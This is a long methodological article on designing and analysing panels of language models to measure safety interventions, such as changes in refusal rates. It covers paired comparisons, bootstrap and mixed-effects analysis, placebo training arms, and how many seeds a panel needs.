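Forking halfway through training loses about 63% of the disagreement between independent runs. Forking with a tenth of the run remaining loses about 82%, although that figure is an extrapolation beyond the tested fork points. Most of the loss comes from sharing the early part of training, and by the same formula, sharing only the first 2.5% loses about 17%. The formula must fail near the end of training, because copies with no separate training are identical and should lose all of the disagreement, but the formula gives a loss of 86%.

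Fine-tuning with LoRA reduces variety further. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues started from a late checkpoint and trained only small added weights. The resulting models disagreed two to four times less than branches from the same checkpoint with all weights trained. A panel of LoRA models built on one checkpoint would therefore make a result look much more stable than it is. The exact figures may not carry over to refusals, since they describe disagreement about the next byte of ordinary text.

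The position of the fork can also change the effect itself. In the experiment by Lu and colleagues, a branch that read safety text lost less refusal during preference optimisation than a branch that read web text. The difference was 9.1 percentage points when they forked at 49 billion tokens, 3.0 at 504 billion (with a standard deviation of 4.5 across seeds) and about 0.5 at 4 trillion. They think the difference shrank because 500 million tokens of safety text are a much smaller share of a longer training history. The difference also almost disappeared when they cut the safety text to 5 million tokens at the earliest fork. An early fork takes little compute, but it can greatly exaggerate the effect the same text would have on a model that has read trillions of tokens.

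Forking from several independent runs can recover some of the lost variety. The panel of 36 was forked from nine independently trained base models, so each comparison has the precision of a shared origin and the experimenter can still see whether the result changes from run to run.

### Matching and placebo arms

If a treated model receives extra training and its counterpart receives none, any difference between them may come from the extra training itself rather than its content. A placebo arm, which gets the same amount of neutral training, separates the two explanations. In the experiment by Lu and colleagues, the branch trained on 500 million tokens of ordinary web text was the placebo. After they removed test prompts that overlapped with the safety text, preference optimisation lowered refusal by 32.2 points in the web branch and 24.0 in the safety branch. A branch with no extra pretraining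 showed the same contrast with the safety branch, so the web text probably did not cause the gap by doing harm.

It is hard to know in advance which text is neutral. Mathematical text and a differently filtered set of web pages gave no protection against the loss of refusals, but synthetic educational text gave substantial protection on one of the three benchmarks. If the educational text had been the only placebo, the safety text would have looked less useful. Using two or three different kinds of placebo is a sensible precaution. For interventions that edit a model's weights, the placebo can be an edit of the same size in a random place, like the random parameter updates in *SafeEvo*.

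Branches trained on the same number of tokens can also differ in how much text they repeat. The safety corpus contained only 219 million distinct tokens, so the safety branch trained on it about 2.3 times to reach 500 million, while the web branch repeated no pages. Lu and colleagues tested whether repetition explained the contrast by training a branch on a single pass through the safety text, and the contrast remained.

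An experimenter can't always match both training budget and capability. Capability matters because a model that has become worse at following instructions may give fewer harmful answers without being any better at refusing. But if the treated model is weaker, training it for longer to compensate makes the budgets unequal. Equal budgets, with capability reported alongside, best suit a developer who wants to know what a fix achieves with a given training budget. The safety branch averaged about 0.9 points lower than the web branch on four capability tests, which seems too little to explain a gap of eight points in lost refusals.

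When the outcome is a change, as it is here, the models should also start from similar behaviour, because a model that refuses 95% of harmful requests can lose far more points than one that refuses 40%. After supervised fine-tuning, the six branches were within about one point of each other on refusal, instruction following and capability. When Lu and colleagues repeated the comparison on Pythia-1B, the starting points did not match. The web branch lost 25.3 points and the safety branch 10.5, a larger gap than before, but Lu and colleagues count this result only as supporting evidence.

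Their main result is also a reason not to expect too much from matching, because branches that scored about the same on the chosen tests responded differently to the same further training. Matching scores rules out some explanations for a later difference, but the models can still differ in ways the tests didn't measure.

### Open suites of models

Few groups can pretrain nine base models, so most panels start from collections released by others. *PolyPythias* includes 50 training runs, with ten seeds at each of five model sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters. All the runs used the same corpus, and each has 154 saved checkpoints, many more than in earlier suites such as MultiBERTs.

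Accuracy on multiple-choice questions was similar across seeds, but the individual answers matched less well. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance level and 1 for identical answers, settled at about 0.5. Two of the 50 runs, seeds 3 and 4 at the largest size, were clear outliers. Both had sudden jumps in training error, and their final accuracy was more than two standard deviations from the average for that size. Statistics computed from their weights became abnormal well before accuracy fell. However, these statistics reliably predicted final performance only after at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps, too late to save much compute by stopping a bad run.

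Anyone who uses these models has to decide whether to exclude the two outliers. A developer who saw such jumps would probably restart the run, so the outliers may not be representative of released models. But they are a fifth of the runs at that size and could shift an average considerably. It is safest to write down the rule for excluding runs before measuring any safety behaviour, because otherwise the experimenter can drop whichever runs don't fit the result they want.

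DataDecide is the natural choice for varying the data. Magnusson and colleagues pretrained its 1,050 models, one for each combination of 25 data mixtures, 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, and three seeds. Only the one-billion-parameter models have three full runs. At every other size, the second and third seeds stop after a quarter of the training compute, so comparing equally trained seeds requires checkpoints from the first quarter of training. The 25 mixtures also overlap heavily, since many are filtered or blended versions of the same few corpora. At one billion parameters, the standard deviation between runs reached 2 points of accuracy on most tasks for some mixtures, which is large enough to obscure a modest difference between two datasets.

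Other suites train models at matched compute budgets. *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs* (2025) released 255 models trained at fixed budgets on three corpora, and used Anthropic's AI risk tests to track how risky tendencies emerge during pretraining. In 2026 the open-source project Marin released Delphi, which goes up to 25 billion parameters and 600 billion tokens and has several seeds at each of its three largest budgets. Delphi can show how results vary with the seed in much larger models, but not how they vary with the data, because it uses a single data mixture.

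Suites of base models like these have no safety training, so the experimenter has to add it before testing a fix that concerns refusals. Chang and colleagues have done this for part of DataDecide. They released their post-trained models at 150 million, 300 million and one billion parameters, along with the judge's labels for every prompt. A group that cannot afford pretraining can therefore start from models that already refuse some harmful requests.

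## How is an intervention's effect estimated from a panel?

Each matched pair in a panel gives one estimate of the effect, which is the treated model's score minus the untreated model's. Suppose an experimenter pretrains five base models from one recipe with different seeds, post-trains each with and without a safety fix, and measures the percentage of harmful answers. The results below are invented.

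| Base model | Without the fix | With the fix | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41 | 32 | −9 |
| 2 | 30 | 23 | −7 |
| 3 | 48 | 36 | −12 |
| 4 | 27 | 28 | +1 |
| 5 | 34 | 26 | −8 |

The mean change is −7.0 points, and the standard deviation of the five changes is 4.85. An experimenter who forgot the pairing and compared the two columns as ten unrelated models would get the same mean, but a 95% interval from −17.2 to +3.2, which includes no effect at all. With the pairing, the interval runs from −13.0 to −1.0. The variance of a difference between a treated score $T$ and an untreated score $U$ shows why:

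$$\operatorname{Var}(T-U)=\operatorname{Var}(T)+\operatorname{Var}(U)-2\operatorname{Cov}(T,U).$$

In the table this is 26.0 + 72.5 − 2 × 37.5 = 23.5. The base models differ a lot, but a model that gives many harmful answers without the fix also tends to give many with it, so most of that difference cancels when one result is subtracted from the other within each pair.

Test items can be paired in the same way, by giving both models the same prompts and comparing their answers prompt by prompt. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calculated how much this helps on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. For two typical models near 50% accuracy, the smallest gap that an unpaired comparison with one answer per problem can detect is about 11 percentage points. Pairing by problem lowers this to about 8 points, and also averaging over repeated answers lowers it to between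 2 and 4.

### The average effect and the next run

The interval from −13.0 to −1.0 is a confidence interval for the mean effect over all the runs the recipe could produce. With $n$ pairs, mean change $\bar d$ and standard deviation $s$, it is

$$\bar d \pm t\,\frac{s}{\sqrt n}.$$

The multiplier $t$ comes from Student's t-distribution and is 2.78 for five pairs. It is larger than the usual 1.96 because five values give only a rough estimate of $s$.

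A developer who plans to train one more model with the fix needs a prediction interval, which describes where the next pair's change is likely to fall:

$$\bar d \pm t\,s\sqrt{1+\frac1n}.$$

For the invented panel, the prediction interval runs from −21.7 to +7.7. The fix very probably helps on average, but under the same assumptions there is about a 13% chance that it makes the next run worse, because its effect varies between runs. Training more pairs narrows the confidence interval towards a point, but it can't narrow the prediction interval beyond the spread between runs. With thousands of pairs and the same mean and standard deviation, the prediction interval would still run from about −16.5 to +2.5.

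Both formulas assume that the effects follow a bell curve, and five values are too few to check this. The prediction interval includes harm only because of base model 4. Without that run, the mean is −9.0 and the interval is −16.7 to −1.3. The run may have been a fluke, or one run in five may really respond badly. We can't tell which from this panel, and dropping the run after seeing its result would not be justified.

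The spread between pairs also includes measurement noise, because each percentage comes from a limited number of sampled answers. If that noise had a standard deviation of 2 points per difference, the true effects would vary with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{4.85^2-2^2}\approx 4.4$ points. In this example, collecting more answers would narrow the prediction interval only slightly.

### Resampling models and test items

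So far the calculation treats the prompts as fixed. All five base models answered the same prompts, so if those prompts happen to suit the fix, all five measured changes will overstate its effect, and the spread between them won't show the error. A claim about harmful requests in general must account for the choice of prompts as well as seeds.

Sellam and colleagues designed the Multi-Bootstrap for this purpose. A bootstrap estimates how much a result would vary if someone repeated the study. It draws new samples from the collected data "with replacement", so an item can appear in a sample several times or not at all. For a panel of matched pairs, the procedure is as follows.

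1. Draw as many pretraining seeds as the panel has, with replacement.
2. Separately, draw as many test items as the test has, again with replacement.
3. Score the treated and untreated models on these seeds and items, using the same draw for both, and average over the seeds.
4. Subtract the untreated average from the treated one and record the difference.
5. Repeat this, say, 1,000 times.

The spread of the recorded differences gives a confidence interval. The p-value for the hypothesis that the fix doesn't help is the share of differences in which the fix made the result worse. Keeping a pair together in step 3 preserves the advantage of pairing. Each result is counted as many times as its seed was drawn multiplied by the times its item was drawn, so if a seed comes up twice and an item three times, that seed's result on that item counts six times. *Regression Analysis of Proportion Outcomes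 with Random Effects* (2018) explains this multiplication for experiments in which people respond to words.

Some panels have several fine-tuning runs for each pretraining run. The Multi-Bootstrap averages over the fine-tuning runs in every resample and does not treat them as extra independent models.

The experimenter uses the unpaired form when the treated and untreated models have no common origin, for example because the intervention starts at the first step of pretraining or because the groups have different architectures. This form draws seeds separately for the two groups but gives both the same items. It assumes that the two groups' errors are uncorrelated, which makes the result cautious unless the correlation is negative. If there is only one untreated model, the experimenter can treat its score as a fixed number and see where it falls among the treated models' scores. This supports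 a claim about beating that particular model, but not about beating its training recipe.

### The gender-bias study

Sellam and colleagues used both forms to settle whether it is better to apply an intervention to a finished copy of BERT or from the start of training. They pretrained 25 copies with different seeds. The intervention was counterfactual data augmentation, which swaps gendered pronouns in the training text so that, for example, "doctor" appears with "she" as often as with "he". After its original 2 million training steps, each copy got 50,000 more on the altered text.

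To measure bias, the researchers trained a small classifier on top of each copy to decide whom a pronoun refers to, using five seeds per copy. They then calculated the bias score from the classifier's answers for 60 occupations.

The copies' bias scores ranged from about 0.1 to 0.7 before treatment and from about 0.0 to 0.4 after. These ranges overlap, but the score fell for most individual copies. The average fell from 0.423 to 0.261, a difference of −0.162 (p = 0.001), while accuracy barely changed (0.626 to 0.623, p = 0.210). This is good evidence that the treatment reduces the bias score for this recipe, not just for a single copy. The evidence that the swapped pronouns caused the reduction is slightly weaker, because the untreated copies received no extra training on ordinary text for comparison.

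To find out whether treatment from the start works better, Sellam and colleagues pretrained another 25 models entirely on the altered text. These had no partners among the original copies, so the comparison was unpaired. The late-treated models averaged 0.256 in this analysis and the early-treated ones 0.192. In the puzzle, the single early-treated model had looked worse than the late-treated one, whereas over 25 runs of each kind early treatment came out ahead. The p-value depends on what the bootstrap resamples:

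| What is resampled | Difference | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Seeds only | −0.070 | 0.005 |
| Occupations only | −0.067 | 0.053 |
| Seeds and occupations | −0.064 | 0.132 |

Resampling only seeds tests whether early treatment would do better again with new training runs and the same 60 occupations, and it very probably would. But the test could have used other occupations, and 60 is a small sample. When the analysis accounts for chance variation in both seeds and occupations, early treatment's advantage is no longer statistically significant.

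If the resampled differences follow a bell curve, the first two p-values imply standard errors of about 0.027 from seeds and 0.041 from occupations. If these errors were independent, the combined standard error would be $\sqrt{0.027^2+0.041^2}\approx 0.050$, but the joint p-value implies about 0.057. The small excess may arise because different runs are biased about different occupations. With a standard error of 0.057, the data are compatible with anything from a reduction of about 0.18 to an increase of about 0.05, so they don't show that early and late treatment are equally good.

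### When there are too few seeds to resample

No bootstrap gives exactly the right variance when two factors are crossed, as seeds and items are here. *Bootstrapping data arrays of arbitrary order* (Owen and Eckles, 2011) attributes the proof to McCullagh (2000). Resampling the two factors independently tends to overstate the variance slightly, which is safer than understating it. *The pigeonhole bootstrap* (Owen, 2007) showed that this method remains reasonable even when many combinations are missing, so it can still be used if a few runs fail.

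These reassurances apply to large datasets. Sellam and colleagues likewise proved that the Multi-Bootstrap is accurate as the numbers of seeds and items both grow, but safety panels often have three or five seeds. Resampling the five changes in the invented panel gives a 95% interval from −10.2 to −2.6, less than two-thirds as wide as the one from the t-distribution. Resampling can't produce values more extreme than the five observed, and the method doesn't correct for how poorly five values determine the spread.

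*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) also found, in simulations of small evaluations, that bootstrap intervals were too narrow in nearly every setting with fewer than 100 test items. Arawjo's software does not report any statistics for fewer than 15 items. The simulations varied the number of items, not the number of trained models, but small samples cause problems in both cases. With five pairs, I would trust the t-interval on the paired changes more than the Multi-Bootstrap, although the t-interval does not account for the choice of prompts.

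### A mixed-effects model with an interaction

The paired changes are enough when all the base models come from one recipe. With several data mixtures, as in the panel of 36 models described earlier, the experimenter also wants to know whether the fix works better on some mixtures than on others. A mixed-effects model estimates the average effect, the differences between mixtures and the chance variation together. For a base model $r$ trained on mixture $m$ and tested on item $i$, let $t$ be 1 with the fix and 0 without it. The score is then

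$$y = \mu + \gamma_m + (\beta + \delta_m)\,t + u_r + v_r\,t + w_i + z_i\,t + \varepsilon.$$

Here $\mu$ is the average score without the fix under a reference mixture, A, and $\gamma_m$ is the difference between that average and the one under mixture $m$. $\beta$ is the fix's effect under A, and the interaction term $\delta_m$ is how much that effect changes under mixture $m$. All of these are fixed effects, meaning particular numbers the experimenter wants to know.

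The remaining terms are random effects, for which the model mainly estimates a spread. Some base models give more harmful answers than others whether or not they get the fix ($u_r$), and some respond more strongly to it ($v_r$). The terms $w_i$ and $z_i$ represent the same two kinds of variation across test items, and $\varepsilon$ is leftover noise. In the notation of lme4, a widely used R package, the model is `score ~ fix * mixture + (1 + fix | run) + (1 + fix | item)`. If each base model has several post-training seeds, adding `(1 + fix | run:seed)` accounts for variation between them.

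Subtracting the untreated score from the treated one removes every term without a $t$:

$$\text{change} = \beta + \delta_m + v_r + z_i + \text{noise}.$$

This is the paired difference again. The confidence interval describes uncertainty about $\beta + \delta_m$, while the prediction interval must also cover a new value of $v_r$.

In the earlier example, the fix produced a 10-point reduction under mixtures A and B but only a 2-point reduction under C, so $\beta = -10$, $\delta_B = 0$ and $\delta_C = +8$. If the effects within a mixture have a standard deviation of 1 point, the contrast between C and the other two has a standard error of about 0.7 points, and the 8-point gap is clear evidence of an interaction. If the standard deviation is 10 points, the standard error is about 7, and a gap of 8 could easily be due to chance.

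Leaving out $v_r$ is a serious mistake because it amounts to assuming that the fix works equally well on every run. In the panel of five pairs, suppose there are 1,000 prompts and a quarter of the answers change label. Treating these as 5,000 independent comparisons would give a standard error of about 0.7 points, instead of the 2.2 implied by the spread between pairs. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026), a study of how well language models grade short answers, found that statistical models without such terms can lead to overly optimistic conclusions.

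Leaving a term out of the statistical model can also make the result look less certain than it is. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) compared six language models on 1,497 questions and at first included a random effect for each subject but none for each question. The analysis therefore ignored the fact that the models had answered the same questions. Adding the missing term lowered the standard error of a difference between two models from 1.57 to 1.30 percentage points.

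An interaction can't be separated from noise if each combination is measured only once. *DEPART* (2026), which compares 7 models on about 18 benchmarks in 54 languages, has one score per combination, so it leaves out the three-way interaction. Repeated runs solve this problem. *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (2026) trained small language models with 16 combinations of design choices. With one seed, it had to estimate the noise from the effects themselves, assuming most were zero, and got 0.0102 on its scale of prediction error. With repeated runs, the estimated noise of a single run was 0.0036, and a main effect averaged over two seeds had a standard error of 0.0013.

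Testing many interactions also produces false positives. When Mandujano Reyes simulated four equally good models and compared every pair without correcting for multiple comparisons, at least one comparison was significant in 19% of simulations. An experimenter who tests a fix separately on 25 data mixtures should expect one or two false positives, and needs to test all the interactions together or use a stricter threshold for each.

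### Yes-or-no outcomes

A refusal either happens or doesn't, so the usual choice is a logistic model, which uses the same terms but predicts the logarithm of the odds of refusal. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) used a logistic model for medical cases that each received 20 repeated answers, with a random effect for the case because answers to the same case are not independent. It tested each effect by comparing how well the model fit the data with and without that effect, which works even when rates are near 0% or 100%. This matters for safety tests because a good assistant refuses almost every plainly harmful request.

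The choice of scale can create or remove an interaction. A fix that halves the odds of a harmful answer takes one model from 50% to 33% and another from 5% to 2.6%. The drop in percentage points is about seven times as large for the first model, even though the fix halves the odds for both. Someone who wants to know how many harmful answers the fix prevents needs percentage points, while the odds may be better for predicting its effect on a model with a different starting rate. If an interaction appears on only one scale, the experimenter should report both.

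The software can also fail to estimate random variation when the panel is small. With weakly clustered yes-or-no data, Mandujano Reyes got a "singular fit", in which the program set the random variation to zero and continued. In a panel of three or four base models, an estimate of zero variation between runs is more likely to mean that there was too little data than that the runs were identical.

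Modelling cannot correct the judge's errors, and training more seeds only makes the biased estimate more precise. An error that affects both members of a pair equally cancels out, but a fix may change the style of the answers and with it the judge's error. Suppose the judge labels 36% of answers harmful without the fix and 29% with it. People then label a random sample from each group and find that the judge overstated the rate by 10 points without the fix and by 6 with it. The corrected rates are 26% and 23%, so the fix reduced harmful answers by 3 points rather than 7.

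This correction is the basic form of prediction-powered inference, which Arawjo recommends whenever a language model does the judging. It requires a random sample of human labels, and the final interval has to include the uncertainty from that sample. The correction is still needed when the judge and humans agree closely. In his simulations of yes-or-no labels, higher agreement lowered the rate of false findings, but not to the intended level.

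### Why seeds are random draws and architectures are not

Treating a factor as random means treating its levels as a sample from a larger population. This suits seeds well because the experimenter picks them arbitrarily, no seed has a meaning of its own, and anyone can draw more from the same population. The spread over five seeds is therefore a rough estimate of the spread over all seeds.

Three architectures are not a sample in this sense. Someone chose them because they were popular, available or interestingly different, and later designs often borrow from earlier ones. The next architecture will not come from a defined population. Even if it did, three values would give only a very rough estimate of that population's spread. If the values are normally distributed, the 95% interval for a standard deviation estimated from three of them runs from about half the estimate to more than six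 times it. With 25 values, it runs from about 0.8 to 1.4 times the estimate. An estimate from three seeds is just as imprecise, but running more seeds can fix that.

The sensible approach is to treat architecture as a fixed effect and report the intervention's effect on each architecture. The conclusion then covers the architectures tested, and extending it to others requires an argument about why the intervention works. For data mixtures, the choice depends on how they were selected. If an experimenter generates 25 mixtures by a random procedure, a random effect makes sense, but three hand-picked corpora are better treated as fixed effects, like architectures.

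*DEPART* is an exception to this rule. It treats interactions between its seven models and the languages as random, because estimating hundreds of separate interactions would overfit. Random effects pull poorly supported estimates towards zero, which makes them more stable. That is a good reason to use them, but the estimated spread still describes only those seven models, not language models in general.

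The statistical model's random effects can also show where the variation comes from. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026) compared two architectures for game-playing agents, using the same seeds, maps and sampling for both. It divided the variation in their paired differences into four parts: training seeds, maps, seeds that do better on particular maps, and noise from repeating a test. In a safety panel, prompts take the place of maps. If most of the variation comes from training seeds, sampling more answers will barely improve the estimate, so this breakdown is the starting point for deciding how many models to train.

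### Comparing which items two models fail on

An intervention can lower the average failure rate while causing new failures on prompts that the untreated model handled well. To detect this, the experimenter calculates the treated and untreated models' failure rates on every prompt and correlates the two lists. Each rate comes from a limited number of answers, so sampling noise lowers the correlation, and even two identical models would correlate below 1.

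Chang and colleagues corrected for this with a formula that the psychologist Charles Spearman published in 1904. A model's reliability $\rho$ is the share of the variation in its measured rates that reflects real differences between prompts. If the noise in the two models is independent, it makes each list more variable without adding to what the lists have in common, so the observed correlation is too small by a factor of $\sqrt{\rho_a\rho_b}$. Dividing by that factor gives the corrected correlation:

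$$r_{\text{corrected}}=\frac{r_{\text{observed}}}{\sqrt{\rho_a\,\rho_b}}.$$

To estimate the reliability, the experimenter splits each model's answers in two, for example into odd-numbered and even-numbered ones, and correlates the rates from the two halves across models. Rates from half the answers are noisier than rates from the full set, so the Spearman–Brown formula converts the correlation $h$ between halves into a reliability of $2h/(1+h)$ for the full set.

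Suppose the halves correlate at 0.67 for model A and 0.54 for model B. The reliabilities are then about 0.80 and 0.70. If the two models' failure rates correlate at 0.60, the corrected value is

$$\frac{0.60}{\sqrt{0.80\times0.70}}\approx0.80.$$

The models fail on more similar prompts than the raw figure suggests, but the remaining gap below 1 is not due to sampling noise.

The corrected correlation between a treated and an untreated model needs a baseline, because retraining without the fix also changes which prompts fail. The natural baseline is the corrected correlation between two untreated models that share a base model and differ only in post-training seed, which averaged 0.984 in the experiments by Chang and colleagues. If a treated and an untreated model from one base model correlated at 0.90, the fix would have changed the pattern of failures more than a new seed does. The experimenter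 would then look at the prompts that got worse.

The correction works poorly for models that almost never fail. Their true failure rates hardly differ between prompts, so most of the measured variation is noise and the reliability is low. With both reliabilities at 0.1, the formula multiplies the observed correlation by ten, so an error of 0.05 becomes 0.5. Corrected correlations can exceed 1. For such models, the experimenter needs harder prompts or many more answers per prompt before comparing patterns of failure.

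## How many models does a panel need?

The answer depends on how much results vary between runs, how small an effect the experimenter wants to detect, and how often a wrong answer is acceptable. If the treated and untreated models come from separate runs, the number of runs needed in each group, or arm, is approximately

$$n \approx \frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\Delta^2},$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance between runs within an arm and $\Delta$ is the smallest effect worth detecting.

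The 1.96 limits false alarms. If the experimenter accepts only differences more than 1.96 standard errors from zero, a useless fix will pass 5% of the time. The 0.84 limits missed effects. If the true effect were exactly at the threshold, the measured difference would fall short half the time. Making the true effect 0.84 standard errors larger raises the chance of detecting it, called power, to 80%, so the true effect has to be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors in size. The factor of 2 is there because chance affects the averages of both arms, which gives their difference a variance of $2\sigma^2/n$.

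With a standard deviation of 5 points between runs, an experimenter needs 16 runs per arm to detect a 5-point effect, 44 for a 3-point effect and 98 for a 2-point effect. Halving the effect quadruples the required number of runs. The formula gives too few runs for very small panels because it doesn't account for the uncertainty in $\sigma$. If the effect is twice the standard deviation, the formula gives four runs per arm, but a t-test needs six.

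### A study that could not afford enough seeds

*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* describes fine-tuning open models to reason in Greek, which barely changed their accuracy. The team blamed the training data for several weeks and built five more datasets. Then they retrained one configuration of a 36-billion-parameter Qwen model with three seeds and got scores of 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. The range of 7.7 points was larger than every effect of data or recipe they had measured, and they withdrew five conclusions they had written down.

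From the standard deviation of 4.4 points, they calculated that confirming their largest effect, 6.3 points, would take about 11 seeds per arm, and that an effect of 3.2 points would take about 40. They chose 90% power, which replaces the 0.84 with 1.28. At 80% power the numbers fall to 8 and 30, still more than most groups would train. One accuracy difference, a 6.9-point effect of a second training phase, did hold up because the evidence came from 15 independently trained models.

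The seed hardly affected some other outcomes. All three models reasoned in Greek, and their typical reasoning length stayed between 132 and 152 words. But the share of answers that lacked the requested final line ranged from 3% to 41%. The number of models in a safety panel should therefore be calculated separately for each outcome. In Chang and colleagues' experiments, a single model's average refusal rate was a less precise guide to its data mixture on harmless prompts (standard error 4.51 points) than on jailbreak prompts (3.44 points). Measuring refusals of harmless prompts as precisely as refusals of jailbreak prompts would take about 70% more models.

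### Estimating the variation between runs

A few runs give only a poor estimate of the $\sigma$ in the formula. The 95% interval for the Greek study's standard deviation runs from 2.3 to 27.7 points, so detecting the 6.3-point effect with 80% power could take anywhere from 3 to about 300 seeds per arm.

Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, showed how a small pilot can mislead in reinforcement learning. In one example, an experimenter who knew the true spread of results would plan 17 runs per algorithm, but one whose five-run pilot underestimated it by 40% would plan seven. They recommend a pilot of at least 20 runs, and then more runs than the sample-size formula gives. They also got a false positive (p = 0.031) when they compared an algorithm with itself using five seeds on each side.

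*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) suggests a smaller pilot of about ten seeds. For pretraining, even that would usually cost more than the planned experiment. Borrowing a standard deviation from another project avoids the pilot but is risky. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026), a study of speech models, the required number of seeds differed by more than a factor of two between two amounts of training data. For one measure of unequal performance across accents, the calculation gave 94 seeds per configuration, which the study calls "more than anyone will train".

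A better option is to pool the variation between seeds across several configurations. *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* used two seeds for most of its 16 configurations and five for one. Any single pair of runs gives a poor estimate of noise, but together the runs gave an estimate as precise as 20 runs of one configuration would. Pooling works if the configurations are all about equally noisy, and two seeds each are too few to establish that.

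Pairing reduces the number of models much further. When each treated model has an untreated counterpart from the same base model, the formula becomes

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,s_d^2}{\Delta^2},$$

where $s_d$ is the standard deviation of the paired changes and $n$ is the number of pairs. In the invented panel of five pairs from the previous section, $s_d$ was 4.85 points. Detecting a 3-point effect with that spread takes 21 pairs, or 42 models. Without pairing, it would take 86 models in each arm, or 172 in total.

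The number of models needed also depends on how the outcome is measured. Using the paired formula, *Memory or a Clock?* found that about ten pairs of game-playing agents were enough to detect a 10-point gap in success rate. Detecting the same gap took about a hundred pairs when each agent was instead given a yes-or-no verdict on whether it had learned the task, because 76% of the variation in that verdict was evaluation noise. Classifying each model in a safety panel as "safe" or "unsafe" would probably waste information similarly, so it is better to analyse the rates.

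### What three seeds can detect

Three seeds, as in DataDecide, are a common compromise. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) used two seeds per design for its models trained on web text at 300 million and 1 billion parameters, and three at 7 billion. Some of its comparisons are based on single runs.

With three separate runs per arm, a t-test has 80% power only if the effect is at least about 3.1 times the standard deviation between runs, or about 10.6 points for the failure rates that Chang and colleagues measured. The test would miss a true reduction of 5 points in roughly seven panels out of ten, so a non-significant result from three seeds is hardly evidence that a fix does nothing. With three matched pairs, the threshold is about 3.3 times the standard deviation of the paired changes. That standard deviation is usually smaller, so matched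 pairs can usually detect an effect of fewer points.

Consistent results from three seeds are weaker evidence than they look. If a fix has no effect, three matched pairs will still all change in the same direction one time in four. With three separate runs per arm, there is still a one in ten chance that every run in one arm will beat every run in the other.

A small panel can be enough when the effect is very large. *Corrective Diffusion Language Models* (2025) compared two ways of training a half-billion-parameter model, with three seeds each. The two methods differed by 0.042 to 0.050 on the main accuracy score, while each method's original run was within 0.0015 of the average of its two new runs. More seeds would have added little to that comparison. A safety fix that nearly eliminates a common failure could have an equally clear effect, but one that lowers the rate of harmful answers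 by a few percentage points needs a larger panel.

### Pretraining seeds, post-training seeds and test items

Suppose an experimenter wants to estimate how often models trained on one data mixture fail. With $n_B$ base models and $n_P$ post-training seeds for each, the standard error of the average satisfies

$$\text{SE}^2=\frac{\sigma_B^2}{n_B}+\frac{\sigma_P^2}{n_B\,n_P}.$$

Here $\sigma_B$ is the standard deviation between base models, and $\sigma_P$ is the standard deviation between post-training seeds on one base model. Chang and colleagues estimated these at 2.7 and 2.1 points. The table applies the formula to several panels. The second and last rows are extrapolations to designs they did not run.

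| Base models | Post-training seeds for each | Total models | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 3.44 |
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 3.0 |
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 2.93 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 2.43 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 1.99 |
| 12 | 1 | 12 | 1.0 |

Three base models, each post-trained once, give a more precise estimate than three post-training runs of one base model. In an illustrative calculation, the variance is about 7.3 between pretraining runs and 4.4 between post-training runs. With three base models, both variances are divided by three, so the standard error is $\sqrt{7.3/3+4.4/3}\approx 2.0$ points. With one base model, only the post-training variance is divided by three, so the standard error is $\sqrt{7.3+4.4/3}\approx 3.0$ points. Even unlimited post-training runs would leave a standard error of 2.7 points, because every model would share the peculiarities of the same pretraining run.

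This argument doesn't require base models to vary more than post-training seeds, which Chang and colleagues could not establish. It only requires them to vary at all. It does, however, count models rather than computation. If one pretraining run costs $c_B$ and one post-training run costs $c_P$, the most efficient number of post-training seeds per base model is about

$$n_P \approx \frac{\sigma_P}{\sigma_B}\sqrt{\frac{c_B}{c_P}}.$$

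If pretraining costs 100 times as much as post-training, this gives about eight post-training seeds per base model. With three base models, going from one seed each to eight would raise the training cost by only 7% and lower the standard error from 1.99 to about 1.6 points, so it makes sense to post-train each base model several times.

These errors matter because the data mixtures have similar failure rates. Across the 25 mixtures, the average failure rates had a standard deviation of 3.5 points, almost the same as the error from measuring one model, so single-model comparisons put two mixtures in the wrong order 23.4% of the time. For mixtures at least 2 points apart, the order was wrong 14.8% of the time. If the true differences and the errors both follow bell curves, using three base models per mixture would still give the wrong order about one time in six.

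The standard errors in the table are for the failure rate of one mixture. The same formula gives the standard error of a fix's effect when it uses the variances of the paired changes, which have to come from a panel trained with and without the fix.

The choice of test prompts adds another source of error. If the fix's effect varies between prompts with standard deviation $\sigma_I$, testing on $n_I$ prompts adds $\sigma_I^2/n_I$ to the variance of an estimate for new prompts, and training more models does not reduce it. Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, found that this kind of error can be larger than the variation between seeds. They pretrained ten 7-billion-parameter models that differed only in their initial weights. On the 164 problems of HumanEval, the scores had a standard deviation of 1.1 points between seeds, while the 95% interval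 for a single model's score was about 4 points either side. Pairing results by problem removes some of that uncertainty, but a group with a test this short should consider writing more prompts before training more models.

Sampling many answers to each prompt often reduces error only slightly. Chang and colleagues collected 20 answers per prompt, which left sampling noise of 0.15 points in the average. With one answer per prompt, the noise would have been about 0.7 points, but the error from measuring a single model would have risen only from 3.44 to 3.5 points. They needed the 20 answers to compare which prompts failed, not to estimate the average. More answers help most when testing one checkpoint on a short list of questions. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites an example by Miller in which more answers lowered the smallest difference a test could reliably detect from 13.2%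 to 7.5%.

### What the models cost

Madaan and colleagues pretrained ten models, each on 256 A100 GPUs for about 60 hours, or roughly 15,000 A100-hours. All ten runs took about 153,000 A100-hours. Evaluating a model on 13 benchmarks took 28 GPU-hours, so one more pretraining run would use as much GPU time as about 550 evaluations. Chang and colleagues cite the compute needed for pretraining to explain why they stopped at one billion parameters.

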